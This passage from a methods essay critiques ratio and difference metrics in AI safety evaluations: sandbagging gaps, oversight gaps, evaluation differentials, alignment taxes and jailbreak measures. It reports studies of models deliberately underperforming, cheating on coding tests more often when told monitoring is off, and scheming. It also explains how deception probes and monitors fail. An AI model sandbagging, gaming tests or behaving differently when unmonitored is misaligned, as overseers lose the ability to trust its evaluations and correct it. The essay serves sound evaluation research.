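Recent commercial models differ much less from one release to the next. Amin's (2026) online dashboard, *The Hidden Alignment Transition in Language Model Scaling*, uses the same kind of ratio for these models, dividing the change in GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) by the change in SWE-bench (programming tasks). From Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to its Sonnet 4.6, the science score fell by 9.3 points and the programming score rose by 2.4, a coupling of −3.88. From Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6, the science score rose by 17.2 points and the programming score by 1.2, a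 coupling of +14.3. Amin describes this as an excursion followed by a recovery.

Both steps include Sonnet 4.6. If its programming score had been one point lower, the couplings would have been −6.6 and +7.8. If we skip Sonnet 4.6 and compare Sonnet 4.5 directly with Opus 4.6, the science score rose by 7.9 points and the programming score by 3.6, which gives an unremarkable coupling of +2.2. The 9.3-point fall in the science score is large, and Sonnet 4.6 may really have been weaker at science. But much of the swing in the ratio comes from the small denominators, which were 2.4 and 1.2 points.

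Reversals are common even without any pattern. If three scores differ only by error, the middle one in the sequence will be the highest or the lowest two times out of three, and the second change will then reverse the first. The similar dips and recoveries at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore weaker evidence of a universal pattern than Amin takes them to be. The sign of the ratio also doesn't show which score fell. Google's dip of −0.83 occurred because the programming score fell while the science score rose, the opposite of what happened at Anthropic.

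### Small denominators

The same sensitivity affects a measure of side effects that Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, propose for attempts to change a model's values. They sort values into ten broad types, such as security, hedonism and power, and steer a model towards or away from one of them, either by putting examples in the prompt or by further training. Before and after the change, the model judges a set of actions on a five-point scale, which they convert into a score between −1 and 1 for each value. The gain is the change in the average score of the target value. Their gain-normalised deviation for any other value is

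(average shift in that value) / |gain on the target value|

The division is meant to put strong and weak interventions on a common scale. However, the gains from prompting in the main results run from 0.02 to 0.83, with a few negative ones, so an off-target shift of 0.01 becomes 0.5 in the weakest successful intervention and 0.012 in the strongest. Even rounding matters at the lower end. A reported gain of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which puts the normalised deviation anywhere from 0.40 to 0.67. Some of the trained versions have gains still closer to zero, including one of −0.005, for which the same shift becomes 2.

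An average over many interventions would mostly reflect the few with the smallest gains. If an analyst plotted the deviations against the gain, weak interventions would probably appear to have the worst side effects, because the deviations have the gain in their denominator. O'Meara and Beaulieu's evolutionary rates fell with time for the same reason.

All nine off-target values in an intervention also share its gain as their denominator. Suppose every intervention shifted tradition and conformity by 0.01, however much it changed the target. Across interventions, the two normalised deviations would correlate perfectly, and the model's commitments to tradition and conformity would seem linked. If one value always rose by 0.01 and the other always fell by 0.01, the deviations would correlate at −1 and the values would seem opposed. If the shifts were unrelated and averaged zero, the normalised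 deviations would not correlate, but their sizes would still tend to be large or small together because a small gain magnifies all nine.

Chen and Shen introduce this ratio as a first summary but do not base their main conclusions on it. They then turn to rank correlations between the shifts in different values across individual test items, which don't involve dividing by the gain. Anyone who wants to compare side effects between interventions can show the raw shifts next to the gains, or compare only interventions with similar gains.

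### When the ratio is the quantity of interest

Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* defends ratios by reversing Pearson's argument. Multiplying two unrelated ratios by z gives the raw measurements x and y, which correlate because both contain z. To the same approximation, the correlation is again 0.5 if the three coefficients of variation are equal. The arithmetic is symmetrical, so whether the ratios or the raw measurements are the better description depends on the causes at work.

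It fairly clearly doesn't make sense to divide a language model's score by its width, because a model twice as wide can't be expected to score about twice as much. In the Pythia table, a tenfold increase in width goes with a 2.6-fold increase in HellaSwag and a fall in TruthfulQA. A percentage score also can't keep rising in proportion to width, because it can't exceed 100. To find out whether width helps, it would be better to compare models that differ in width but have the same number of parameters and the same training data.

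Dividing by X is easier to justify for some other safety metrics. In the earlier example, a warning note makes every model hold back one correct answer in five. The difference X − Y is larger for more capable models, but the share held back, (X − Y)/X, is 20 percent for all of them. If the note does work this way, the share is the right measure and the difference is misleading. A plot of Y against X gives some indication of whether it does, because the points should then lie near a straight line through the origin.

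Even the right ratio has measurement error in its denominator. Suppose a model's true scores are 60 without the note and 48 with it, so the true share held back is 20 percent. If luck raises the first score to 65, the share appears to be 26 percent, and if bad luck lowers it to 55, the share appears to be 13 percent. Across many such models, those with higher measured baselines would seem to hold back a larger share, although the true share is the same for all of them. The jailbreak tax, which divides lost accuracy by original accuracy, has the same problem.

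## Checking sandbagging gaps and other differences between test conditions

Evaluators usually look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by testing the same model in two conditions and subtracting one score from the other. They use the same design for other kinds of misbehaviour that may depend on cues that the model is being watched. The table lists the main versions and the sign of the correlation that measurement error alone would produce between each difference and one of its components.

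| Metric | Formula | Component | Correlation from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging gap, by elicitation | score after evaluators try to draw out full ability − ordinary score | Ordinary score | Negative |
| Sandbagging gap, by warning note | plain score − score with a note that the test measures dangerous capabilities | Plain score | Positive |
| Oversight gap | misbehaviour rate when unmonitored − rate when monitored | Monitored rate | Negative |
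| Evaluation Differential | rate of a behaviour in test-like prompts − rate in deployment-like prompts | Test-like rate | Positive |

The first two rows have opposite signs, although both are meant to measure sandbagging. If no model sandbags and capability is measured by the ordinary score, evaluators who use elicitation will tend to find that weak models hide more ability, while those who use a warning note will tend to find that strong models do. The general formulas above give the expected size of each correlation.

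### Elicited minus observed performance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team of researchers prepared five models and trained two of them to perform worse unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two. Because the first team knew the password, it could measure how much each model underperformed without it. The second team's best method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct worked answer and see how much its score rose.

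The rise was a poor measure of the amount hidden. One sandbagging model, Oak, gained about 36 points on a set of hacking challenges, but the password raised its score by only 13. Two honest models also gained 10 points each on one of their tests. Some of these gains probably came from ordinary learning from the example. Some may have come from selection, because the team trained for many rounds and kept the one with the largest rise. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. With 100 questions, 50 percent accuracy and independent errors, the best of five equally good rounds would overstate the true level by about 6 points on average. Testing the chosen round again on new questions would remove this excess.

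Taylor and colleagues also report that the other sandbagging model, Cedar, gained most from training on the tests where it was sandbagging most. The gain is the trained score minus the default score, and the amount of sandbagging is the password score minus the default score, so the two share a baseline. If the three scores varied equally across tests and correlated equally with one another, we would expect a correlation of 0.5 from the shared baseline alone. Cedar also always scored higher after training than with the password, which is better evidence because that comparison doesn't use the default score.

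A model qualified as a sandbagger in the game if it scored at least 10 points higher with the password on at least one test and the difference was significant by McNemar's test on 100 questions. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which both conditions gave the same result and checks whether the rest split evenly. If the password turned 10 wrong answers into right ones and no right answers into wrong ones, p is 0.002. If it corrected 20 answers and made 10 others wrong, the gap is still 10 points but p is about 0.10. The test is a sensible way to check whether one model has a gap, but it doesn't prevent spurious correlations across models, because each gap still contains the error in its baseline.

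### Suppressed scores that are all alike

If a warning note makes every model guess, their scores all fall to 25 percent and the gap correlates perfectly with capability, even though the note affected every model the same way. In a real test, luck in guessing would weaken the correlation a little. With 100 questions per condition and true plain scores averaging about 50 percent, it would be 0.85 if those true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, and 0.96 if they had a standard deviation of 15 points.

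Any other score shared by all the models has the same effect as the guessing rate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured each model's baseline on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then told it to aim for particular accuracies and compared the results with the baseline. They concluded that models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following are "more susceptible to sandbagging". That may be true, but suppose every model is told to score 50 percent and does so. The gap is then the baseline minus 50, so stronger models have larger gaps even though all of them obeyed equally well. The distance between each model's score and its target would measure obedience better, because it doesn't include the baseline.

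A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might also aim for a fixed score. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) works out the best strategy for an imaginary agent that gains from dangerous actions but is shut down if its total danger score reaches a threshold. Over 50 tasks, the agent's favourite action would have earned it about 3,920 points, but its best strategy was to hold back and try to stay below a threshold of 200 or 1,000. Agents with different abilities facing the same threshold would therefore tend to finish with similar scores. The more capable agents would really be hiding more, but only because they would have scored higher without holding back.

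However, suppressed scores are not always alike. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to sandbag on 2,000 ten-option questions, where guessing would give 10 percent.

| Model | Honest score | Sandbagging score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.0 | 21.7 | 16.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.0 | 40.5 | 2.5 |
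| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.1 | 43.8 | 1.3 |

Only Llama clearly followed the instruction, and its score stayed well above the guessing rate. The gap correlates with the honest score at −0.98 because the sandbagging scores are spread about three times as widely as the honest ones. Three models are far too few to draw any conclusions about capability, but the sign of the correlation evidently depends on which models comply.

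Llama sandbagged mainly by favouring certain positions in the list of options, and chose the fifth about half the time. When Cacioli rotated the options, Llama scored 72.1 percent on questions where the correct answer was fifth and 4.3 percent where it was first. An answer key with many correct answers in fifth place would therefore have shrunk the sandbagging gap even if the model behaved the same way.

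### Misbehaviour with and without monitoring

*Propensities Please* measures the oversight gap before and after a further round of training. The gap is the rate of misbehaviour when a model has been told that monitoring is off, minus the rate when it has reason to think monitoring is on. In the first test below, misbehaviour means withholding unwelcome facts from a customer. In the other two, it means cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

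| Test | Stage | Monitored | Unmonitored | Oversight gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty to a customer | Before | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| | After | 14 | 90 | 76 |
| ImpossibleBench | Before | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| | After | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| EvilGenie | Before | 3 | 39 | 36 |
| | After | 32 | 100 | 68 |

On ImpossibleBench the monitored rate is zero at both stages, so the gap equals the unmonitored rate. The two would correlate at exactly 1 across any set of models with a monitored rate of zero. Across the study's seven combinations of model, test and prompt, including its sandbagging test, the gap after training correlates at 0.91 with the rate in the condition meant to bring out the misbehaviour.

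On EvilGenie, the model went from almost never cheating under monitoring to cheating in about a third of its attempts. The researchers publish both rates and describe this as a partial erosion of oversight sensitivity. A reader could not have known this from the gap alone, which rose from 36 to 68 points and so suggests that the model became more sensitive to monitoring. The 68-point gap is also larger than the 58-point gap on ImpossibleBench, where the model never cheated under monitoring.

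Once the unmonitored rate reaches 100 percent, the gap is 100 minus the monitored rate. Before training, most of the EvilGenie gap came from the unmonitored rate, but afterwards only the monitored rate could change it. The researchers track the change in the gap to cancel out any general increase in misbehaviour. This works if such an increase adds the same number of points to both rates, but a rate of 100 percent cannot rise. Any further general increase in cheating would therefore raise only the monitored rate and make the gap smaller.

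The EvilGenie figures also leave out a third task, on which the gap narrowed after training because the model had started looking up stored answers even when monitored. The researchers explain that the instructions did not explicitly forbid this. They removed the task after seeing its results and call the remaining analysis exploratory. Removing a task because its gap has shrunk tends to increase the average gap.

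### Test-like and deployment-like prompts

For any behaviour that evaluators can score, Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential (ED) as P_T − P_D, where P_T is the average score in test-like contexts and P_D is the average in contexts that resemble ordinary use. They require the scoring rule to give the same answer the same mark in both contexts, because a stricter judge in one could create a differential on its own.

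In their worked example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test cases, and developers want to claim that it will scheme in no more than 10 percent of cases in deployment. Other evidence suggests an ED of −20 points. The deployment rate, P_D, is then 5 − (−20) = 25 percent, and the claim fails. The claim depends only on P_D, so it is safer to measure P_D directly where possible. An ED taken from a different experiment adds the errors of both scores in that experiment to the error in the new P_T.

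The ED also contains the test result, so correlating the two is risky. Suppose every model in a study truly schemes in 5 percent of test-like cases and 25 percent of deployment-like ones, and evaluators test each model on 100 separate cases of each kind. Sampling error alone would make the ED correlate at +0.45 with the test rate and −0.89 with the deployment rate. Because the correlation with the test rate is positive, the models with the lowest test rates would tend to have the most negative EDs. They would appear to be hiding the most scheming, even though their low test rates were due to chance.

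To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide the ED by the pooled standard deviation of the scores within each context (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, that standard deviation depends on the two rates, so the normalised ED contains P_T in both its numerator and its denominator. An ED of −20 points becomes about −0.58 if the rates are 5 and 25 percent, but about −0.41 if they are 40 and 60 percent. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting the raw ED as well.

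*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) instead uses an absolute difference, called the Safety Validity Gap. It tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests in several framings. Telling the models that a grader would assess their answers lowered average compliance from 18.0 to 13.2 percent. An absolute difference has no sign, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel when averaged across models. If framing had no effect and the errors were independent, a model that complied with 5 percent of requests would still show an average gap of 1.7 points, and one that complied with 50 percent would show 4.0 points. The more compliant models would seem more sensitive to framing only because rates near 50 percent are noisier.

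Using the same requests in every framing reduces these figures. Nayan and colleagues also repeated 120 harmless prompts without any change and found an average gap of only 0.14 points. That rules out serious faults in the testing software, but models presumably comply with nearly all harmless prompts, so this check would detect little noise. They also report signed differences, which avoid the problem. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

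Another of their results may involve regression to the mean. They measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, then repeated this with a prompt telling the model that it was being tested. Scores fell most in instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests), such as Phi-4, which dropped by 0.102. They rose most in small or untuned models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, which gained 0.077. Nayan and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models give too much weight to the added prompt. But those models tended to start with higher scores, and high scores tend to fall on a second measurement. A repeat run without the added prompt would show how much of the pattern appears without it.

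### Choosing questions the model has already answered correctly

The sandbagging test in *Propensities Please* uses 135 data-analysis questions. The model first answers each one once in the plain condition. The researchers then add the warning note and count only the questions the model got right the first time. This is sensible because a wrong answer to a question the model can't do isn't a sign of sandbagging. But one correct answer doesn't prove that the model can reliably get the question right.

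Suppose an honest model always answers half of the questions correctly and has a 50 percent chance on each of the others. On a 100-question test it gets about 75 right, 50 reliably and 25 by luck. The evaluator keeps those 75 and asks them again. The model gets the 50 right again, but only about 12.5 of the 25, so it scores 62.5 out of 75, or 83 percent. It scored 100 percent on these questions the first time because the evaluator kept only the ones it had answered correctly. Its score therefore appears to drop by 17 points, even though the model did not sandbag and the note had no effect.

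The size of the false drop depends on how many of the correct answers were lucky, which usually changes with capability.

| Questions always right | Questions at 50 percent | First-run score | Score on kept questions when asked again | False drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 55 | 59 | 41 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 83 | 17 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 97 | 3 |

Here the weakest model seems to sandbag most, even though all the models are honest. If the evaluator had instead kept all the questions and subtracted one score from the other, error would have made stronger models seem to sandbag more.

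In general, if p is a model's chance of success on a question, the expected false drop is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of p. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, even if many of its answers are wrong. A stronger model can therefore have a larger false drop than a weaker one if its answers vary more between runs. On average, the false drop can't exceed 100 percent minus the first-run score, because the kept questions are at least as easy for the model as the full set.

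The appendix to *Propensities Please* describes one plain run per question, and the comparison is with that same run, not a second one. A wrong answer, however, counts as sandbagging only if another language model reads the whole transcript and judges the mistake deliberate. An honest slip therefore adds to the rate only if the judge misclassifies it. By this measure, the model sandbagged on 43 percent of the kept questions before the further training and 96 percent afterwards, against 0 percent in the plain condition both times.

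Selection can't explain figures that large. Before the further training, the researchers had 132 usable plain attempts and 110 usable attempts with the note, so the model must have answered at least 83 percent of the plain questions correctly. Even if the judge had called every honest mistake deliberate, the expected false rate would have been at most 17 percent. An evaluator who counted wrong answers without a judge couldn't separate honest mistakes from deliberate ones, and the false drop could easily hide a real effect of 10 or 15 points.

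Researchers can fix this by running the plain condition again on the kept questions and subtracting the note score from that second plain score. In the first example, both scores would be about 83 percent, so the gap would be zero. Requiring several correct answers before keeping a question reduces the false drop but doesn't eliminate it. If the model had to be right three times in a row, about 6 of the 50 uncertain questions would still be kept, and the false drop would be nearly 6 points.

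### Detectors that react to wrong answers

Some evaluators try to detect sandbagging through trusted monitoring, in which a model they trust reads another model's answers and rates how suspicious they look. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that these ratings largely followed whether the answer was right, with correct answers rated less suspicious (correlation −0.66).

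A monitor's suspicion ratings and the sandbagging gap can share a component that doesn't appear in any formula. Suppose a monitor rates wrong answers as more suspicious, and an evaluator tests it by correlating its average rating with the gap, X − Y. Each additional wrong answer under the warning note lowers Y, which widens the gap, and also raises the average rating. The two would correlate even if the monitor couldn't tell a deliberate mistake from an honest one. Comparing ratings among wrong answers only would be a fairer test.

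Lin and colleagues found a different confound in their probes, simple classifiers trained to separate deceptive from honest text by its embedding (a list of numbers representing the text). The probes caught 89 percent of the sandbagging in an evaluation that mixed several models, but 2 percent when the honest and sandbagged answers came from the same model. They had learned to identify which model wrote the text, and could separate two models even when both were honest. This same-model control applies to the probes and doesn't correct the monitor's −0.66. Lin and colleagues recommend that future studies use same-model pairs, control for correctness and include comparisons between honest models.

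Taylor and colleagues made two of these checks on another kind of probe, which reads a model's internal activity. Cedar's deception scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, and the difference remained after they controlled for whether the answers were correct. Poor performance misled their human investigators more easily. Yew, one of the honest models, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing so that it would look larger. The investigators expected better performance from a larger model and estimated a 95 percent probability that Yew was sandbagging.

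Other methods use the pattern of answers instead of the number of mistakes. One check in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), for example, flags models with an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers. It catches selective sandbagging but largely misses uniform sandbagging, so the study adds a separate test for shifts in a model's estimated ability. Lin and colleagues used cross-context consistency to catch 67 percent of sandbagging with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. As *Same Question, Different Lies* explains, this method involves asking the same question in different words. A model that lacks the ability should make consistent mistakes, while one that is pretending has to keep choosing how to look weak and will tend to contradict itself. But an honest model that is unsure of half its answers will contradict itself too, so the false-alarm rate should be measured on honest models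 with about the same accuracy as the suspected model.

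## Checking alignment taxes and jailbreak measures

An alignment tax compares a model's score before safety training, X, with its score afterward, Y. The absolute tax is X − Y and the relative tax is (X − Y)/X, so a fall from 80 to 72 percent is an absolute tax of 8 points and a relative tax of 10 percent. Chance error that raises X also raises both taxes. As with the warning-note gap, measurement error will make the tax look larger for capable models if X is also the measure of capability, and smaller if Y is.

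### From a talk to a metric

"Alignment tax" was originally a broad term. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) uses it for the cost of insisting on AI systems that share human values. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 speech by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates development expense and delayed release from lost performance, the only one of the three that is a difference between two scores.

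Leike recalls that OpenAI saw scores on question answering and translation fall while it trained the first InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Mixing pretraining text back in recovered most of the loss. Leike prefers to measure the tax as the extra computing a model needs to regain its old score. If the model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. This measure still uses the baseline score X as the target, so if luck raised X by 3 points, the model has to make up 3 points that it never lost.

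*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that reasoning training weakened a model's safety, and that safety training then restored it at the expense of reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This makes the loss true by definition, but the evidence is more mixed. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted people's choices. Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, but aligned models won by about four to one in one-shot games.

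*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as an absolute difference on a general test suite. *SAVeR²* (2026) does the same for reasoning, but counts a tax only if the score falls. Ignoring rises biases the average tax upward. Suppose training changes nothing, accuracy is near 50 percent, and each score comes from its own 100 questions. The score then falls about half the time, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Counting every rise as zero gives an average tax of 2.8 points.

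Measuring losses in points or as shares can also change which language seems to lose more from alignment. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares aligned and unaligned models within each language, so that poor performance that predates alignment isn't mistaken for a loss caused by it. Suppose alignment lowers usefulness from 80 to 72 in one language and from 40 to 34 in another. The first language loses more in points (8 against 6), but the second loses a larger share (15 percent against 10).

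### Several trained versions, one base checkpoint

Researchers often train several versions from one base checkpoint and subtract each new score from the same baseline. An error in that baseline affects every version's tax, and adding more versions doesn't remove it. If each score comes from its own set of 100 questions and accuracy is near 50 percent, the average tax over eight versions has a standard error of 5.3 points. With unlimited versions, it would still be 5.0 points. Testing the base checkpoint on 800 questions instead would reduce the standard error for eight versions to 2.5 points.

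If all the versions come from one checkpoint, the baseline is a constant that shifts all their scores equally, so it can't create a correlation among them. But when an analyst pools several base models, the taxes of two training methods share each model's baseline error, and we would expect the taxes to have a correlation of 0.5 under the conditions worked out earlier.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained one small model eight times with different random seeds and compared each result with the same starting checkpoint. The training data covered preferences about style and tool choice, with no refusal tasks, so the measured tax reflects preference training more than safety training. Each test had 160 questions about financial filings.

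| Test | Baseline | Average after training | Change | 90% interval from seeds | 90% interval from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Writing a tool command | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Sorting requests into five classes | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

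The interval from seeds is calculated as if the baseline were exact. The interval from questions is calculated by resampling the questions for the base model and the trained versions together, so it includes the uncertainty from a lucky set of questions. Yuan decided in advance to call two scores equivalent only if both intervals lay within 5 points of zero. The tool-command test passed on seeds but failed on questions, so anyone who had looked only at the eight seeds would have missed the problem.

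A baseline near 100 percent also leaves almost no room for gains. On the tool-command test, the base model missed only 2 of 160 questions, and the eight versions together produced 45 losses and no gains. If retraining reversed the result on a random 4 percent of questions, the apparent tax would be 3.9 points from a baseline of 98.75 percent and zero from a baseline of 50 percent. Yuan's losses were less random than that, since five questions account for 28 of the 45. The ceiling also can't explain the result on the sorting test, which had the lowest baseline and the largest loss.

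The scoring rule can produce a much larger false tax than either of these. Partway through training, the extraction test averaged 61.6 percent under strict matching and 98.8 percent when the scorer accepted "1" for "Item 1".

### Tax per unit of safety gained

Dividing the tax by the gain in a safety score to compare training methods adds a second noisy difference, as the gain-normalised deviations did. Suppose a base model has a true safety score of 60, and three methods raise it to 65, 70 and 80, each lowering capability by 4 points. The tax per point of safety gained is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If noise puts the measured baseline safety score at 63, these ratios become 2.0, 0.57 and 0.24. This error in the shared baseline makes the weakest method's ratio about eight times the strongest's, when the true figure is four times.

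The tax and the safety gain can share a component even when neither is a ratio. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on safety and lower on usefulness, so the tax and the gain will correlate even though the model has lost no ability. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately on harmless questions would show this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, because existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off.

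Small numbers are a problem here too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the one that improved safety more also reduced capability more. With only two datasets, this pattern would appear half the time even if safety and capability loss were unrelated.

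### Changes scaled to the worst attainable rate

Domingues and colleagues divide each change in bad behaviour by the room it had left to grow. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20 to 60 percent covers 40 of the 80 points available, so the shift is 0.5. The baseline appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If G = 1 − r is the rate of acceptable behaviour, the formula becomes (G − G′)/G, which is a relative tax on good behaviour.

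Errors in r distort the shift more when r is high. Take two behaviours with a true shift of 0.5, one rising from 10 to 55 percent and the other from 70 to 85 percent. If chance raises each measured baseline by 3 points, the first shift falls to 0.48 and the second to 0.44. The scale is also asymmetric. A shift can't exceed 1, but eliminating a behaviour with a base rate of 70 percent gives −2.33, which would dominate an average over eight behaviours.

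Deception had base rates between 46 and 70 percent in this study, so its scaled shifts should be interpreted carefully. For Llama-3.3-70B, deception has the largest scaled shift at 0.446, ahead of hallucination at 0.406. Deception's raw increase was about 13 to 24 points, and hallucination rose by more than that if its base rate was below about 40 percent. For Gemma-4-31B, deception ranks first with or without the scaling, because it rose by at least about 12 points and no other behaviour can have risen by more than 7. Domingues and colleagues publish the base rates and raw changes, so readers can check this for every model.

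They also flag any model that loses more than 5 percentage points of capability while its misalignment rises, because a less able model can give worse answers without any change in disposition. Two of the eight models exceeded this threshold, Ministral-3-14B with a loss of 6.67 points and Gemma-3-4B with 5.85. The others stayed within 1.7 points of their baselines. Across all eight, the published capability changes and average shifts correlate at −0.66, but the correlation weakens to −0.24 without Ministral, which had by far the largest shift. Capability loss may therefore explain part of Ministral's result, but there is little sign that it explains the other models' results. The flag itself depends on a difference score, so a baseline capability score that is high by chance can push a model over the threshold.

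### The jailbreak delta

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The jailbreak delta is the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests under attack, minus the rate without an attack. A higher rate without an attack lowers the largest possible delta. If a model already complies with 40 percent of harmful requests without an attack, its delta can be at most 60 points, compared with 100 for a model that never does.

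Suppose an attack raises model A's rate of harmful responses from 5 to 65 percent and model B's from 40 to 90 percent. Model A has the larger delta, 60 points against 50, although B is more dangerous both with and without the attack. Dividing each delta by the largest increase possible for that model reverses the order, giving 0.63 for A and 0.83 for B. If an attack works every time on every model, the delta equals 100 minus the rate without the attack, so the two correlate at −1.

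Measurement error also makes the correlation between the delta and the ordinary compliance rate more negative. If every model truly complies with 20 percent of requests without the attack and 60 percent with it, and each rate is measured on 100 separate requests, the two would correlate at −0.63. An evaluator might conclude that safer models are more vulnerable to attack.

### How the jailbreak tax works

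A model can comply with a forbidden request and still give a useless answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens. Because the quality of bomb instructions is hard to grade, the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then tried to jailbreak them. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from the WMDP test, 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, and competition problems from MATH at several levels of difficulty.

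Three methods produced the refusals: an instruction in the system prompt, fine-tuning, and rewording maths problems to sound criminal. The last method, EvilMath, relies on the safety training a model already has. The system prompt made the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refuse 99.6 percent of GSM8K questions. Refusal training did little harm to other abilities. On humanities and social science questions, the 8-billion version scored 83.6 percent before the training and 84.6 or 84.1 percent afterwards, depending on the method.

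The eight attacks were a system prompt jailbreak, fine-tuning, many-shot jailbreaking, GCG, AutoDAN, MultiJail, PAIR and TAP. For each one, Nikolić and colleagues calculated

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model, before it learned to refuse. JailUtil is the accuracy of the attacked model on the questions it did not refuse. JailSucc, the success rate, is the share of questions the attacked model did not refuse.

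The system prompt jailbreak had no effect on accuracy in the main experiment, and fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaking had little. Nikolić and colleagues report that other attacks reduced accuracy by up to 92 percent. PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 91 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on EvilMath fell by up to 26 percent.

For the EvilMath figure, Nikolić and colleagues kept a question only if the model had correctly answered a harmless rewording of it, about unicorns and potions. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky, as with the sandbagging questions. They report that the model's baseline on the harmless versions was 56.5 percent. This can't be its score on the kept questions in the run that selected them, which would be 100 percent. A fresh baseline run on the kept questions would again correct for the lucky answers.

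Nikolić and colleagues then asked whether the tax depends on the attack's success rate, the task's difficulty or the model's capability. They found no clear correlation with success rate or difficulty, and larger models did not have a lower tax. Each of these variables is connected to a term in the formula. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use its published accuracies where available.

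### Attack success

When different attacks are compared on the same model and test, BaseUtil is constant, so errors in it can't create a correlation. The success rate affects JailUtil because it determines which answers count.

Suppose a model gets 95 percent of easy questions right and 65 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so BaseUtil is 80. An attack that doesn't reduce the model's accuracy but gets answers only to the easy questions has a JailUtil of 95 and a tax of −19 percent. If it got answers only to the hard questions, the tax would be +19 percent. An attack that gets only the easy answers and cuts their accuracy from 95 to 80 percent would have a tax of zero. To avoid this, the evaluator can calculate BaseUtil on only the questions that the attacked model answered.

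To count as a success, the answer must also be in a set format. (At one point the paper's wording also requires the answer to be correct, which would make JailUtil 100 percent by definition, but its formulas and results show that wrong answers count as successes too.) If an attack confuses a model so badly that it breaks the format, the damage lowers JailSucc but is not reflected in JailUtil.

A correlation near zero between attack success and the tax could result from two effects that cancel. Attacks that get through only on easy questions would have low success and a low tax, which produces a positive correlation. Attacks that confuse the model would have low success and a high tax, which produces a negative one.

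The evidence for no relationship is also weak. With only eight attacks, a correlation must be at least about 0.71 in magnitude to be unlikely by chance. Tax estimates are also noisier for attacks that rarely succeed. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on less than 20 percent of WMDP questions, so its JailUtil is calculated from fewer than 200 answers. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for an attack that succeeds on all 1,000 questions.

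### Task difficulty

The tax is the loss in points divided by the baseline, and harder tasks have lower baselines. For the 70-billion model, the same loss in points is therefore a larger tax on harder tasks.

| Task | Baseline accuracy | Tax from a 20-point loss | Points lost at an 80 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.9 | 21% | 75 |
| MATH level 1 | 90.1 | 22% | 72 |
| MATH level 3 | 77.1 | 26% | 62 |
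| MATH level 5 | 44.5 | 45% | 36 |

If attacks lowered accuracy by a fixed number of points, the tax would double between level 1 and level 5. Nikolić and colleagues saw no such rise, so the loss in points must generally have shrunk as the problems got harder. PAIR's 91 percent tax on GSM8K is a loss of 85 points. On level 5 its tax was still above 80 percent, but the loss can't have been more than 44.5 points because the model's baseline accuracy was only 44.5 percent.

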